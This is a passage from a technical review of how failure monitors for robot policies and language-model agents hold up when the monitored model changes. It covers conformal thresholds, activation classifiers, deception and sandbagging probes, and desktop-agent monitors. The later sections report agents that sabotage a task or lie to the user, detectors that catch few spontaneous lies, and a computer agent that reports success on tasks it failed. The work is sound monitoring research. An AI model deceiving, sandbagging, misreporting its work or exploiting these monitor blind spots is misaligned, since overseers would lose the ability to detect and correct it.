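where w(s) is the weight from the unlabelled data. With the missed-grasp figures, unlabelled data would give a miss about 8 times the weight of a clean grasp. Among successes the correct ratio is only 1.8, because few of the deployed policy's misses end well. The inflated weight could push the threshold too high and let more failures through. In the retry example, too, someone had to know which of the deployed policy's rollouts had succeeded before saying that half of the successes were retries.

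Most monitors also set their threshold on the highest score in a whole rollout. If both policies start from the same situations, a rollout's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the action's probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under the original policy. When each of 100 actions is 5% more likely under the deployed policy, the weight is about 130. The method in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which predicts a policy's future reward, has a similar tradeoff because its weights are harder to estimate when they cover more steps.

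### Bounding the damage without weights

If nobody can estimate the weights, total variation still limits how wrong the old threshold can be. A false alarm is an event, so its probability under the two policies can't differ by more than the total variation between their successes. In the retry example, the total variation is 50% − 21% = 29%, so the false alarm rate could have risen from the 20% target to at most 49%. It actually rose to 37.5%.

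Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, had already used a bound of this kind for missed alarms. Their main test was a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The network had trained on images from clear mornings and failed in heavy rain or snow. A monitor scored how unfamiliar the images were and stopped the aircraft when the score was too high. An estimate counted as a fault if it was off by more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position.

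Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on recorded faults, so they could bound the miss rate:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1) + TV(P, P′).

Here δ is the chosen tolerance and n is the number of recorded faults. P is the distribution of states, estimates and scores at the first fault in the calibration runs, and P′ is the same distribution in deployment. A useful monitor with a total tolerance of 5% needs at least 20 recorded faults. The total variation between P and P′ covers changes in the weather as well as in the controller, but according to the paper, nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The formula therefore shows that the guarantee weakens, but not by how much.

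They made the last term zero by collecting the calibration runs with the controller they planned to deploy. During these runs, a supervisor that knew the aircraft's true position stopped it at the first fault. After 100 calibration runs, they tested the monitor on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a 5% tolerance.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* instead adds a safety margin to the threshold after each policy update, equal to the most that the update could have changed the scores. For a failure monitor, this would work if an engineer knew that no successful rollout's score could rise by more than, say, 2. This limit is hard to establish for a score computed by a neural network, and a generous margin would make the monitor miss failures, just as a high threshold does. *Distributed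 Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes a method that keeps adjusting its thresholds during use. The method's guarantee applies to the long-run average, so it would allow many errors just after an update.

### Limiting the new policy instead

Another option is to keep the new policy close to one whose risk is known. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀, whose risk is within the user's tolerance, and a new policy π₁ trained for better performance. They limit the probability of each action to β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

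π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)),

where x is the situation in which the policy acts. A small β gives nearly the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one.

Suppose a robot that has missed a grasp can either back off, which leads to failure 2% of the time, or push on, which leads to failure 30% of the time. The safe policy pushes on in 10% of cases and fails in 4.8%, while the new policy pushes on in 80% and fails in 24.4%. Setting β = 2 limits the probability of pushing on to 0.2, which equals the new policy's probability of backing off. After rescaling, the robot chooses each action half the time and fails in 16% of cases. With β = 1, it pushes on a third of the time and fails in 11% of cases.

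The method estimates the risk at each value of β by weighting the safe policy's recorded outcomes. It starts with the most cautious β and increases it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next unknown case, exceeds the tolerance. Starting from the cautious end avoids picking a β that looks safe only by luck. The guarantee includes a small extra term for how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. It also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

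In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated protein design task. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method kept this share under control, and tolerances somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a program chose which data to learn from, and the method held its rule violations to the 20% target on three datasets.

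None of these experiments used a robot, and the method would be hard to transfer to one. It can generate a protein sequence, reject it and generate another before anyone uses it, but a robot can't undo an attempt. Limiting one action at a time doesn't solve this, because each action changes the states that follow, and the guarantee holds only if the distribution of situations stays the same. The method also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which a human demonstrator can't provide. It controls how often the policy breaks a rule, so the monitor's false alarm rate would still need to be calibrated separately.

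### Or collect 20 new successes

The simplest correction is to set a new threshold from the deployed policy's own successes, as Huang and colleagues did. Their control program failed half the time on the needle task, so collecting 19 successes would take about 38 attempts. π0.5 succeeded 19% of the time on the tabletop arm, so it would need about 100 attempts.

Weighted calibration still requires most of this work. Its classifier needs data from the deployed policy, so the robot has to run either way, and the method only removes the need for labels. Watching 40 short recordings to see whether the robot picked up a needle doesn't take long. Successful runs of the new policy also reflect every difference between the policies, including jerkier retries and states that the source policy never reached, and calibrating on them doesn't require estimating weights.

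Labelling by hand also lets an engineer decide what counts as acceptable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes removing rollouts in which the robot succeeded but moved jerkily, then calibrating on 50 successes for each simulated environment. The threshold is then based only on smooth successes, so the monitor can raise an alarm for jerky ones.

Weighting is more attractive when outcomes take a long time to become known, or when the target is very low and the source data are plentiful. For example, a 1% target needs 99 new successes, while a team may already have 1,000 demonstrations. Even with that many demonstrations, the rollouts most typical of the new policy, those with a weight above about 10, would get an infinite threshold.

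Total variation and Conformal Policy Control have other uses. If total variation can be estimated, an engineer can use it to see that an old threshold may no longer hold. Conformal Policy Control could limit the risk while a new policy collects its first rollouts, provided both policies' action probabilities are available.

In the retry example, a threshold set from 19 new successes would be 5 about half the time and usually 4 or 6 otherwise. The monitor would therefore miss much the same failures as it does after weighting.

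## What does data from the deployed policy add, and how long does it stay valid?

An engineer can reset a monitor's alarm threshold using twenty new successes from the deployed policy. But if the monitor scores that policy's harmless retries higher than its failures, the engineer needs to fit a new score to labelled successes and failures from the deployed policy. This removes the mismatch between the source and deployed policies, at least until someone updates the deployed policy.

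### One classifier for many tasks

*SAFE* takes this approach for VLAs. At each step t, a small network g turns the VLA's last layer of internal activations, e_t, into a number, and the score is a running total,

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total up on failed rollouts and down on successful ones. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per decision, because the VLA has already computed the activations.

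People often give a VLA tasks that nobody has recorded, so the team also tested the monitor on tasks left out of its training. They compared it with a simpler method that stores all the training activations and scores a new one by whether it lies closer to those from failures or those from successes. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three random choices of held-out tasks.

| Policy and simulator | Classifier, training tasks | Classifier, new tasks | Distance score, training tasks | Distance score, new tasks |
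|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On average, the classifier loses only 0.03 on new tasks. On the training tasks it does no better than the distance score, so its accuracy there comes mostly from the labelled activations rather than the network. The network helps on new tasks, mainly in SimplerEnv, where each test used a single new task per robot.

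The largest loss on LIBERO, for π0-FAST, may come mostly from missing information about which tasks are hard, rather than from worse recognition of failure. As in the Foresight tests on the same ten tasks, a classifier can score well by learning which of its training tasks are hard, but it can't learn this about a task that isn't in its training data.

The real-robot test avoids this problem. The team ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks until they had 30 successes and 30 failures for each, 780 rollouts in all, so knowing the task doesn't help predict the outcome. The classifier again ranked failures better than the alternatives did. But in all these tests the policy stayed the same and only the task changed, so they don't show whether the classifier would still work after a policy update.

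### Adding rollouts from altered scenes

Rollouts from the deployed policy can still be collected under conditions that differ from those in deployment. *SAFECAST* adds rollouts from slightly altered episodes to the SAFE classifier's training and calibration data. It places an extra object in the scene or rewords the instruction, without changing the goal, and runs the policy again. It labels each new rollout by its own outcome, since the policy may now behave differently. In simulation, it also discards a rollout if the arm's path is nearly the same as in one already kept.

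They tested the result under larger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. Their main measure is F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms:

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M),

where C is the number of failures caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of failures missed. A monitor that always raises an alarm gets 2p / (1 + p), where p is the policy's failure rate. If the policy fails 58% of the time, that comes to 0.73.

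The table gives F1 averaged over nine false alarm targets from 10% to 90%. The last three columns show where the team used the altered rollouts.

| Policy | Always alarm | No altered rollouts | Training only | Calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
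| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The altered rollouts helped in every row. The largest gain was for π0 on the real robot, but there the monitor still did worse than a permanent alarm, even at the 90% target (0.67). At the 10% target, F1 was 0.30, so the monitor caught roughly 18 to 31% of the failures, depending on the false alarm rate. *SAFECAST* also reports gains in AUROC, but its figures cover only the part of the curve that its targets reach, so they aren't comparable with ordinary AUROCs.

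Part of the gain may come from having more failures to learn from, whether or not the scenes were altered. For π0 in simulation, the ordinary training set had 436 successes and only 16 failures, and the altered rollouts added 15 more failures. Adding 15 failures from unaltered scenes might also have helped.

The monitor generally did worse when the team added other kinds of alteration, such as changes to the lighting and the table's texture, and pooled everything than when it used only extra objects and rewordings. Simulated rollouts, which are easier to collect, looked more promising. A classifier trained on them and calibrated on altered real rollouts reached an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data. Both scores are again below the 0.73 of a monitor that always raises an alarm.

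### What can about 20 real attempts teach a monitor?

Few teams will collect 780 real rollouts for a monitor. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses far fewer, from π0.5 running on a real arm with a five-fingered hand. The policy failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups.

Their monitor breaks the policy's activations into thousands of features, only a few dozen of which are active at any moment. An automatic rule names any feature that is active almost only when a recognizable fact holds, such as "the hand is about to close". A linear classifier then learns from labelled attempts how the named features behave before and during failures. Because the classifier is linear, the team can trace each alarm to the features that caused it.

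Because there were so few attempts, they tested on each one after training on all the others. The table gives AUROC with its 95% interval.

| Monitor | Stove | Cups |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.85) |
| Named features | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) |
| Best variant | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) |

On these results, either of the main monitors could be excellent or useless. The best variant's result on the stove task does rule out chance performance, since it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. But the team chose that variant after seeing the results, so the figure is optimistic, even though they had fixed all the designs beforehand. Another design, which takes the highest of three scores, reached only 0.43 on the cups.

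On the cup task, the best monitor variant detected all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognize.

The team attributes the low accuracy to the short recordings of each failure, not to the number of attempts. Training on 14 attempts instead of 6 didn't raise AUROC, although results varied by about 0.1 depending on which training attempts were randomly drawn, which could hide a modest improvement. Longer recordings would probably improve the monitor, but they wouldn't make the test much more precise, because the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of test attempts. By the usual formula, narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side of an AUROC of 0.70 takes over 400 attempts, even if half of them fail. An engineer may therefore need far more rollouts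 to evaluate a monitor than to train it.

A policy update would make this worse, because a retrained policy would probably need new features and names as well as new labelled attempts.

### Monitors that keep learning

Developers can keep the data current by collecting it while the robot works. An early example is *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), by Liu, Dass and colleagues. A person watches the robot and takes over when something looks wrong, and these interventions provide the examples of trouble. Between rounds of deployment, the team retrain both the policy and its failure predictors on the new data. Labeling takes little extra work, since someone is already supervising. But the labels mark when the person lost confidence in the robot, which isn't always when the policy would have failed. Because the person took over, nobody finds out how the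 attempt would have ended.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update the monitor after every attempt instead. (They also mention ARMADA, a 2026 system in which people help several robots. It moves its alarm threshold after each missed failure or false alarm.) Their monitor, SFF, starts as an ordinary classifier on the policy's activations. After deployment, all of its network stays fixed except the last layer, a list of 130 weights θ. At each decision c the fixed part produces 130 numbers z_c, and the score is θ · z_c. After each attempt, SFF picks the θ that minimizes

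Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_c (y_k − θ · z_c)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here k runs over the attempts so far, c runs over the n_k decisions in attempt k, and y_k is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The full formula also discounts old attempts very slightly. The second term keeps θ near its original value θ₀ while there are few outcomes. The monitor needs only running sums, so it stores no past attempts. It takes about 2 milliseconds per decision on a small onboard computer.

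The threshold τ has its own update rule and moves only after successes. With a 10% false alarm target, τ rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one, so it settles where 10% of successes trigger a false alarm. If τ also moved after failures, the rule would hold alarms to 10% of all attempts. With a policy that fails 40% of the time, even a perfect monitor could then flag only a quarter of the failures. When Jadhav and colleagues tried updating τ after failures too on one set of tasks, the share of failures flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

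The success-only rule guarantees that, after N successes, the false alarm rate since deployment is within 21/N of the target. This margin is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 after 1,000. In simulation, the false alarm rate was 8 to 9% overall but reached 19 to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed at the same time.

### How much does continued learning help?

To test the ranking on real data, Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded attempts by four VLAs on small tabletop arms, feeding each recording through the policy that had produced it to recompute the activations. They trained a monitor on 15 attempts at one task, then gave it more attempts at the same task, and then attempts at another task without signaling the change. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the VLA, so switching tasks also changed the policy's weights.

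They compared failures only with successes at the same task, and only up to the length of the shortest attempt, so a monitor couldn't score well by recognizing hard tasks or long attempts. The table shows AUROC after the switch, averaged over the four VLAs.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Frozen after the first 15 attempts | 0.54 |
| Started afresh at the switch | 0.61 |
| Retrained on all past attempts, every 20 attempts | 0.63 |
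| SFF | 0.66 |

The frozen monitor was barely better than guessing. SFF did about as poorly in the first ten attempts after a switch, scoring 0.53, but it reached 0.71 in attempts 21 to 30, while the frozen monitor stayed at 0.51. So a monitor that learns from outcomes gives little protection just after an update, when an engineer knows least about the new policy.

SFF also beat the monitor that started afresh, even though that monitor was given the exact time of the switch. Data from the old policy was therefore still somewhat useful. Resetting SFF's weights to θ₀ at the switch lowered its AUROC by 0.03, and making it forget old attempts faster made almost no difference.

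Continued learning hurts performance when nothing changes. On further attempts at the first task, SFF reached 0.56, the frozen monitor 0.62 and a SAFE classifier 0.68. After the switch, the SAFE classifier fell to about 0.55. This is a much larger drop than the 0.03 that *SAFE* reports for new tasks, but *SAFE* trained on several tasks and kept the same policy. Here the classifier was trained on ten attempts at one task (the other five set the threshold) and then applied to the activations of a different network.

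The experiment can't separate the effect of a new policy from the effect of a new task, because 38 of the 40 switches changed both. The other two, between versions of a policy that unclips a cable, changed only the policy, but the reported averages combine them with the rest. Results also differed between VLAs. At the switch, the frozen monitor's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55 for π0.5 but stayed at 0.58 for π0. SFF's gain on π0 therefore came from improving a monitor that was already weak before the switch.

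Gains were smaller in simulated tests with a single policy and changing conditions. SFF improved on the frozen monitor by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five sets of tasks and was 0.01 worse on the fifth. On one of the five, a familiarity score that was not trained on outcomes reached 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SFF.

SFF also needs a reliable label after every attempt. On the real recordings, reversing a fifth of the labels lowered SFF's score by 0.04, delaying each label by five attempts lowered it by 0.02, and removing half of them lowered it by 0.06, about half of SFF's advantage. The monitor can itself cause missing labels, because when an attempt is stopped at an alarm, no one learns whether it would have succeeded. In simulation, stopping the robot at half of the alarms made little difference. The real recordings can't be used to check whether the false alarm rate would hold, because five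 calibration attempts are too few to set a 10% threshold.

### Fewer failures, but harder to see

A policy update can also weaken a monitor that doesn't use the policy's activations. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated arm that has to put a 4 cm cube into a shallow tray. The monitor is a general vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which judges from one image of the finished attempt whether it succeeded. The model, question, camera and threshold stay the same throughout.

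The failure of interest is a hover, in which the arm carries the cube to the tray but never lets go. The tray's rim is 2 cm above its floor, and the camera faces the tray from the front at a low angle. If the arm holds the cube above the rim, the image shows a gap beneath it. If the bottom of the cube is below the rim, the rim can hide the gap and make the cube look as if it were resting in the tray.

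Guan and colleagues staged hovers above and below the rim in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim as successes, but it accepted 148 of the 160 below it. An earlier test had staged only hovers above the rim, so the judge appeared to have no blind spot for this camera and task.

The policy is a script with adjustable settings, such as how high to hold the cube before releasing it and how often to release it at all. In each round, the team ran the script 100 times with settings drawn at random from a distribution. They then fitted the next round's distribution to the settings of the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. This training did not use the judge's verdicts. One control kept the original distribution throughout, and another refitted it to all attempts, including failures. The table covers five rounds with 20 random seeds, or 10,000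 attempts per column.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

The trained policy hovers far less often, but the judge misses a larger share of the hovers that remain. The two effects combine by a simple identity:

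undetected failures per attempt = failure rate × miss rate.

In the pooled counts, the untrained policy produced 1,592 hovers, and the judge accepted 497 of them. The trained policy produced 175, and the judge accepted 86. The hover rate fell by a factor of 9.1 and the judge's miss rate rose by a factor of 1.6, so undetected hovers fell by a factor of 5.8.

Whether monitoring got worse depends on what the operator needs to know. One need is to know how likely a success verdict is to be wrong. If the judge accepts every real success, as it did in a smaller test, and we ignore other kinds of failure, the share of accepted attempts that are hovers falls from about 7% with the untrained policy to 0.9% with the trained one. But an operator who relies on the judge to catch a failure that has already happened is worse off, because the judge now misses half of the hovers.

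### Why did the miss rate rise?

The judge did not change, and it was about as accurate as before at each height. It accepted 86% of the untrained policy's hovers below the rim and 90% of the trained policy's. Above the rim, it accepted 6% and 5%. If we apply the untrained policy's two rates to the trained policy's mix of heights, the expected miss rate is 48%, close to the 49% in the pooled counts. The change in the mix of failures therefore accounts for over 90% of the increase. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift. A reported miss rate for hovers is an average over one policy's hovers, so it can be very different for another policy.

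The refitted control shows that learning from successes explains only part of the rise in the miss rate. Refitting to all attempts raised the miss rate by 10.3 percentage points without changing the success rate, and selecting successes added another 8.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 15.8). The first increase probably occurred because the fitted distribution favors low heights, whereas the original script drew heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm. The team calculated that this change in shape alone raises the share of target heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%.

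The script's design probably explains much of the rest. It caps the probability of releasing the cube at 98%, and the trained policy reached that cap in every round after the first. About 2% of the policy's attempts at the tray therefore ended without a release, which is close to the 1.8% that ended in hovers. The script also uses the same height setting whether or not it releases the cube, so when training on successes lowered the release height, it also lowered the height of the remaining hovers.

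A neural policy might not have either property. With enough training it might stop hovering altogether, or its last hovers might be high ones that the judge catches easily. The team tried a neural policy on a stacking task, but an early version hovered in only 3 of 500 attempts, too few to test the effect. The experiment shows that a better policy's remaining failures can be harder to detect, even when training never rewards it for fooling the judge, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

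### Is it worth collecting new failures?

As a policy improves, successes take fewer attempts to collect and failures take more. Setting a new threshold with a 5% false alarm target requires 19 successes, which take about 28 attempts with the untrained tray policy and about 20 with the trained one. Collecting 30 failures takes about 90 attempts with the untrained policy and about 1,000 with the trained one, or about 1,700 if all 30 have to be hovers.

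Over those 1,700 attempts, the judge would miss about 15 hovers. If the new data then halved the miss rate, the monitor would catch about four more hovers per 1,000 attempts. The policy would have to run unchanged for thousands more attempts before those extra detections equaled the number of hovers missed during data collection. If a missed failure means a cube left in the gripper, few engineers would bother collecting the data. If it could injure someone, even a small reduction in misses may justify the effort, but the team would need a safer way to collect failures than waiting for them to happen.

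Someone also has to label these attempts without relying on the judge, since it accepts half of the hovers. When Guan and colleagues trained the script on attempts that a smaller vision-language model had accepted, success reached only 75.6%, compared with 97.0% when the simulator supplied the labels. With the same tray and camera, the model often accepted attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray, and cubes ended up there more often after training than before. When the model also had to accept each attempt from a second camera, success rose to 94.0%.

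Staging failures is faster than waiting for them. The tray-rim test found the weakness directly with 320 staged placements, but someone first had to suspect that height mattered. Guan and colleagues ran it after looking at the hovers that a trained policy had produced. A few natural failures may therefore be enough to suggest which ones to stage, even if they are too few to train a classifier.

A different camera view may solve the problem without new training data. The judge accepted none of the same 160 hovers below the rim when shown them from directly above, 16 from the side, and all 160 from an oblique angle. An engineer would therefore have to test the new view on both staged hovers and successes before relying on it.

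## Does the same problem arise with language-model agents?

Developers usually train monitors of language models on staged failures, because the behavior they want to catch, such as lying to the user or sabotaging a task, rarely occurs spontaneously. Most of the training examples are text that the monitored model didn't write, or wrote only because someone told it to lie. A monitor trained this way can misjudge the model's own behavior, much as a monitor fitted to a human operator can misjudge a robot policy.

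### Probes and borrowed text

Many of these monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b.

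Researchers can fit a probe to the monitored model's own activations by running text from other sources through it. But the activations may be different when the model reads someone else's lie than when it writes its own.

Kirch and colleagues compared probes trained on the monitored model's own responses with probes trained on prompted responses or on other models' text. Their study, from November 2025 and later presented at the ACL 2026 conference, covered eight behaviors in several language models. Probes transferred better for behaviors that are visible in the text than for those that depend on intent, such as deception. This makes sense because a refusal looks much the same whoever wrote it, whereas a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake.

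Kirch and colleagues also proposed a way to predict failures when natural examples are too rare to test on. The researcher gives the model an incentive to show the behavior, without instructing it to, and tests the probe on the responses. Probes that passed this test also tended to work on natural responses. Based on the test, they predict that probes for deception and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may fail in real use. This prediction is hard to check because there are too few natural examples of these behaviors.

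### Does the model's own text make a better lie detector?

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Each prompt contained some facts, including a sensitive one, and a user's question. In the off-policy data, people or other models wrote both answers. In the on-policy data, the monitored Llama model wrote both, often with an added instruction to deceive, and a second model checked the labels.

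The table compares false alarms on truthful answers when the threshold is set to catch a chosen share of the lies.

| Detector trained on | Used on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Others' text | Others' text | Lowest for both model sizes |
| Others' text | Model's own text | Highest; over half of truthful answers for the 8B model at strict settings |
| Model's own text | Others' text | Nearly as high as in the row above for the 70B model |
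| Model's own text | Model's own text | Low for the 70B model unless the detector must catch more than 90% of lies |

The detector did better when its training data came from the same source as the text it checked, so on-policy data helped only when the detector was used on the model's own text. The researchers used the detector to choose which answers a careful reviewer would check during further training. For the 70B model, all four combinations of the two sources led to about the same amount of undetected deception after that training.

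Even when a detector is trained and tested on text from the same model, lies told on instruction still differ from spontaneous ones. In the test data, only 122 of the 70B model's 2,928 deceptive answers came without an instruction to deceive. A detector that ranked the instructed lies perfectly and these 122 at random would have an AUROC of about 0.98, the figure the paper reports for all lies together. For the spontaneous lies alone, the researchers calculated how often a lie scored higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt.

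| Model | Detector trained on others' text | Detector trained on model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, spontaneous lies | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama 70B, spontaneous lies | 0.53 | 0.72 |

For instructed lies, the figures were between 0.90 and 1.00. On-policy data helped somewhat with spontaneous lies, but at its threshold the detector still flagged only 9% of the smaller model's and 2% of the larger model's.

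Some of these answers may not be lies. In one example, a logistics system had let explosives through, and the "deceptive" answer disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful one. Labelling errors probably matter more among spontaneous lies, because a model that isn't told to deceive mostly answers truthfully, so a few mislabelled truthful answers can make up a large share of the supposed lies.

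*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much better results with another Llama 70B model. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones, with almost no loss from the transfer. As with the robot policies, transfer worked better in one direction than the other.

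The 0.918 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from several choices of where in the text to take the activations. The instructed-lie probes also failed to distinguish fabrication reliably from omission and honesty, identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious instructed ones.

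### A change of subject matter

Kirch and colleagues found that changing the subject of the text reduced accuracy more than changing its author. They recommend that a team with no on-policy examples on the right subject use off-policy text on that subject rather than the model's own text on a different one.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why probes perform much worse when the subject changes. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other sets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for probes trained on the subject they were tested on.

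The role-play data did contain the information needed to detect sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 directions and searched for the few that worked best on the new subject. With about 14 directions and weights still learned from role-play alone, AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The original probe had relied on other directions, which seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play scenarios. This is another case of shortcut learning, and the search needed labelled examples from the new subject to avoid it. When a language model instead picked directions from written descriptions of them, AUROC reached only 0.66.

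A probe trained on one kind of conversation can rank answers almost entirely backwards on another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes to recognize true answers using only conversations in which the model answered honestly. On deceptive conversations, their AUROC was close to zero. In honest conversations, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe can learn to track either, but the two differ when the model lies. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000. A robot monitor trained only on successes has a similar problem, since its data can't show which features of a success would also be present in a failure.

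### Does more varied data solve the problem?

Training on more varied data often helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 broke down when the writing style changed. After training on several styles, the probes reached about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried this on a much larger scale. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 kinds of source, nearly all written by models other than the ones they monitored. When they had a model write its own lies, they added text from other sources so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. They also used larger probes that combine activations from many layers and positions.

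The researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out a computer task for a user while also pursuing a hidden one. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and answered it once with "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other cancels anything in the conversation that raises both. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that saw only the agents' actions. Accuracy was still rising when the training set reached 153,000 examples.

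Off-policy training can therefore produce a monitor that works well on a model's own actions. But the researchers instructed the agents to pursue the hidden task, so the test provides little evidence about spontaneous sabotage. They also set the thresholds for their detection rates on the test data, so nobody knows whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have worked as well.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue against using a single probe for all deception. In their tests, a universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because they picked the probes after seeing the results. They used simple linear probes, so the larger probes and dataset in *Telling FIBS* may have overcome part of the problem.

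### Two computer agents that fail differently

Other monitors are meant to detect ordinary task failure, as most robot monitors are. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored two agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. Its monitor uses only what the agent's software already records, such as screenshots, actions, timing and written reasoning, and doesn't use activations. Both agents attempted the same 361 tasks. The one built on Qwen3.7-plus completed 290, and the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 113.

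UI-TARS often failed by looping, and 147 of its attempts ran to the limit of 100 steps. The Qwen agent stopped and reported success in 64 of its 71 failures, and it never used its option to declare failure. The table gives the AUROC of some leading signals for each agent.

| UI-TARS | AUROC | Qwen agent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to earlier screens | 0.77 | Total length of text output | 0.80 |
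| Few new screens | 0.76 | Largest departure from a normal step | 0.79 |
| Repeated actions | 0.75 | Phrases such as "try again" | 0.76 |
| Identical successive thoughts | 0.74 | Unexpected next screen | 0.74 |

Text length also reached 0.82 on UI-TARS, higher than any of the looping signals. So the signal that carries over best is that failing attempts run long. But a fixed length limit may not carry over, because UI-TARS took 2.8 times as many steps as the Qwen agent on the same tasks.

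Combining signals helped with only one agent. On the Qwen agent, adding timing, reasoning and screen signals to length raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. When the team refitted the monitor to UI-TARS, adding timing and screen signals lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.77. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that one monitor fits all agents, but they expect the method of watching external behavior and calibrating on successes to carry over.

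Their alarm works by adding up evidence. At each step t, the monitor combines six signals into a number S_t, which is high when the step looks unlike those in successful attempts, and updates a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5).

W_t falls back after a brief anomaly but keeps rising if the trouble continues, until it passes the threshold. The team sets the threshold using successes that were not used to fit the signals. They start with a very high value and lower it step by step until a statistical test can no longer rule out a false alarm rate above the target. With 95% confidence, the chosen threshold meets the target on future successes of the same kind. For a 5% target, this stricter guarantee requires at least 59 successes, compared with 19 for the conformal rule.

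With a 10% target, the alarm caught 42% of the Qwen agent's failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of its successes. It caught none of the five failures in word-processing and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently.

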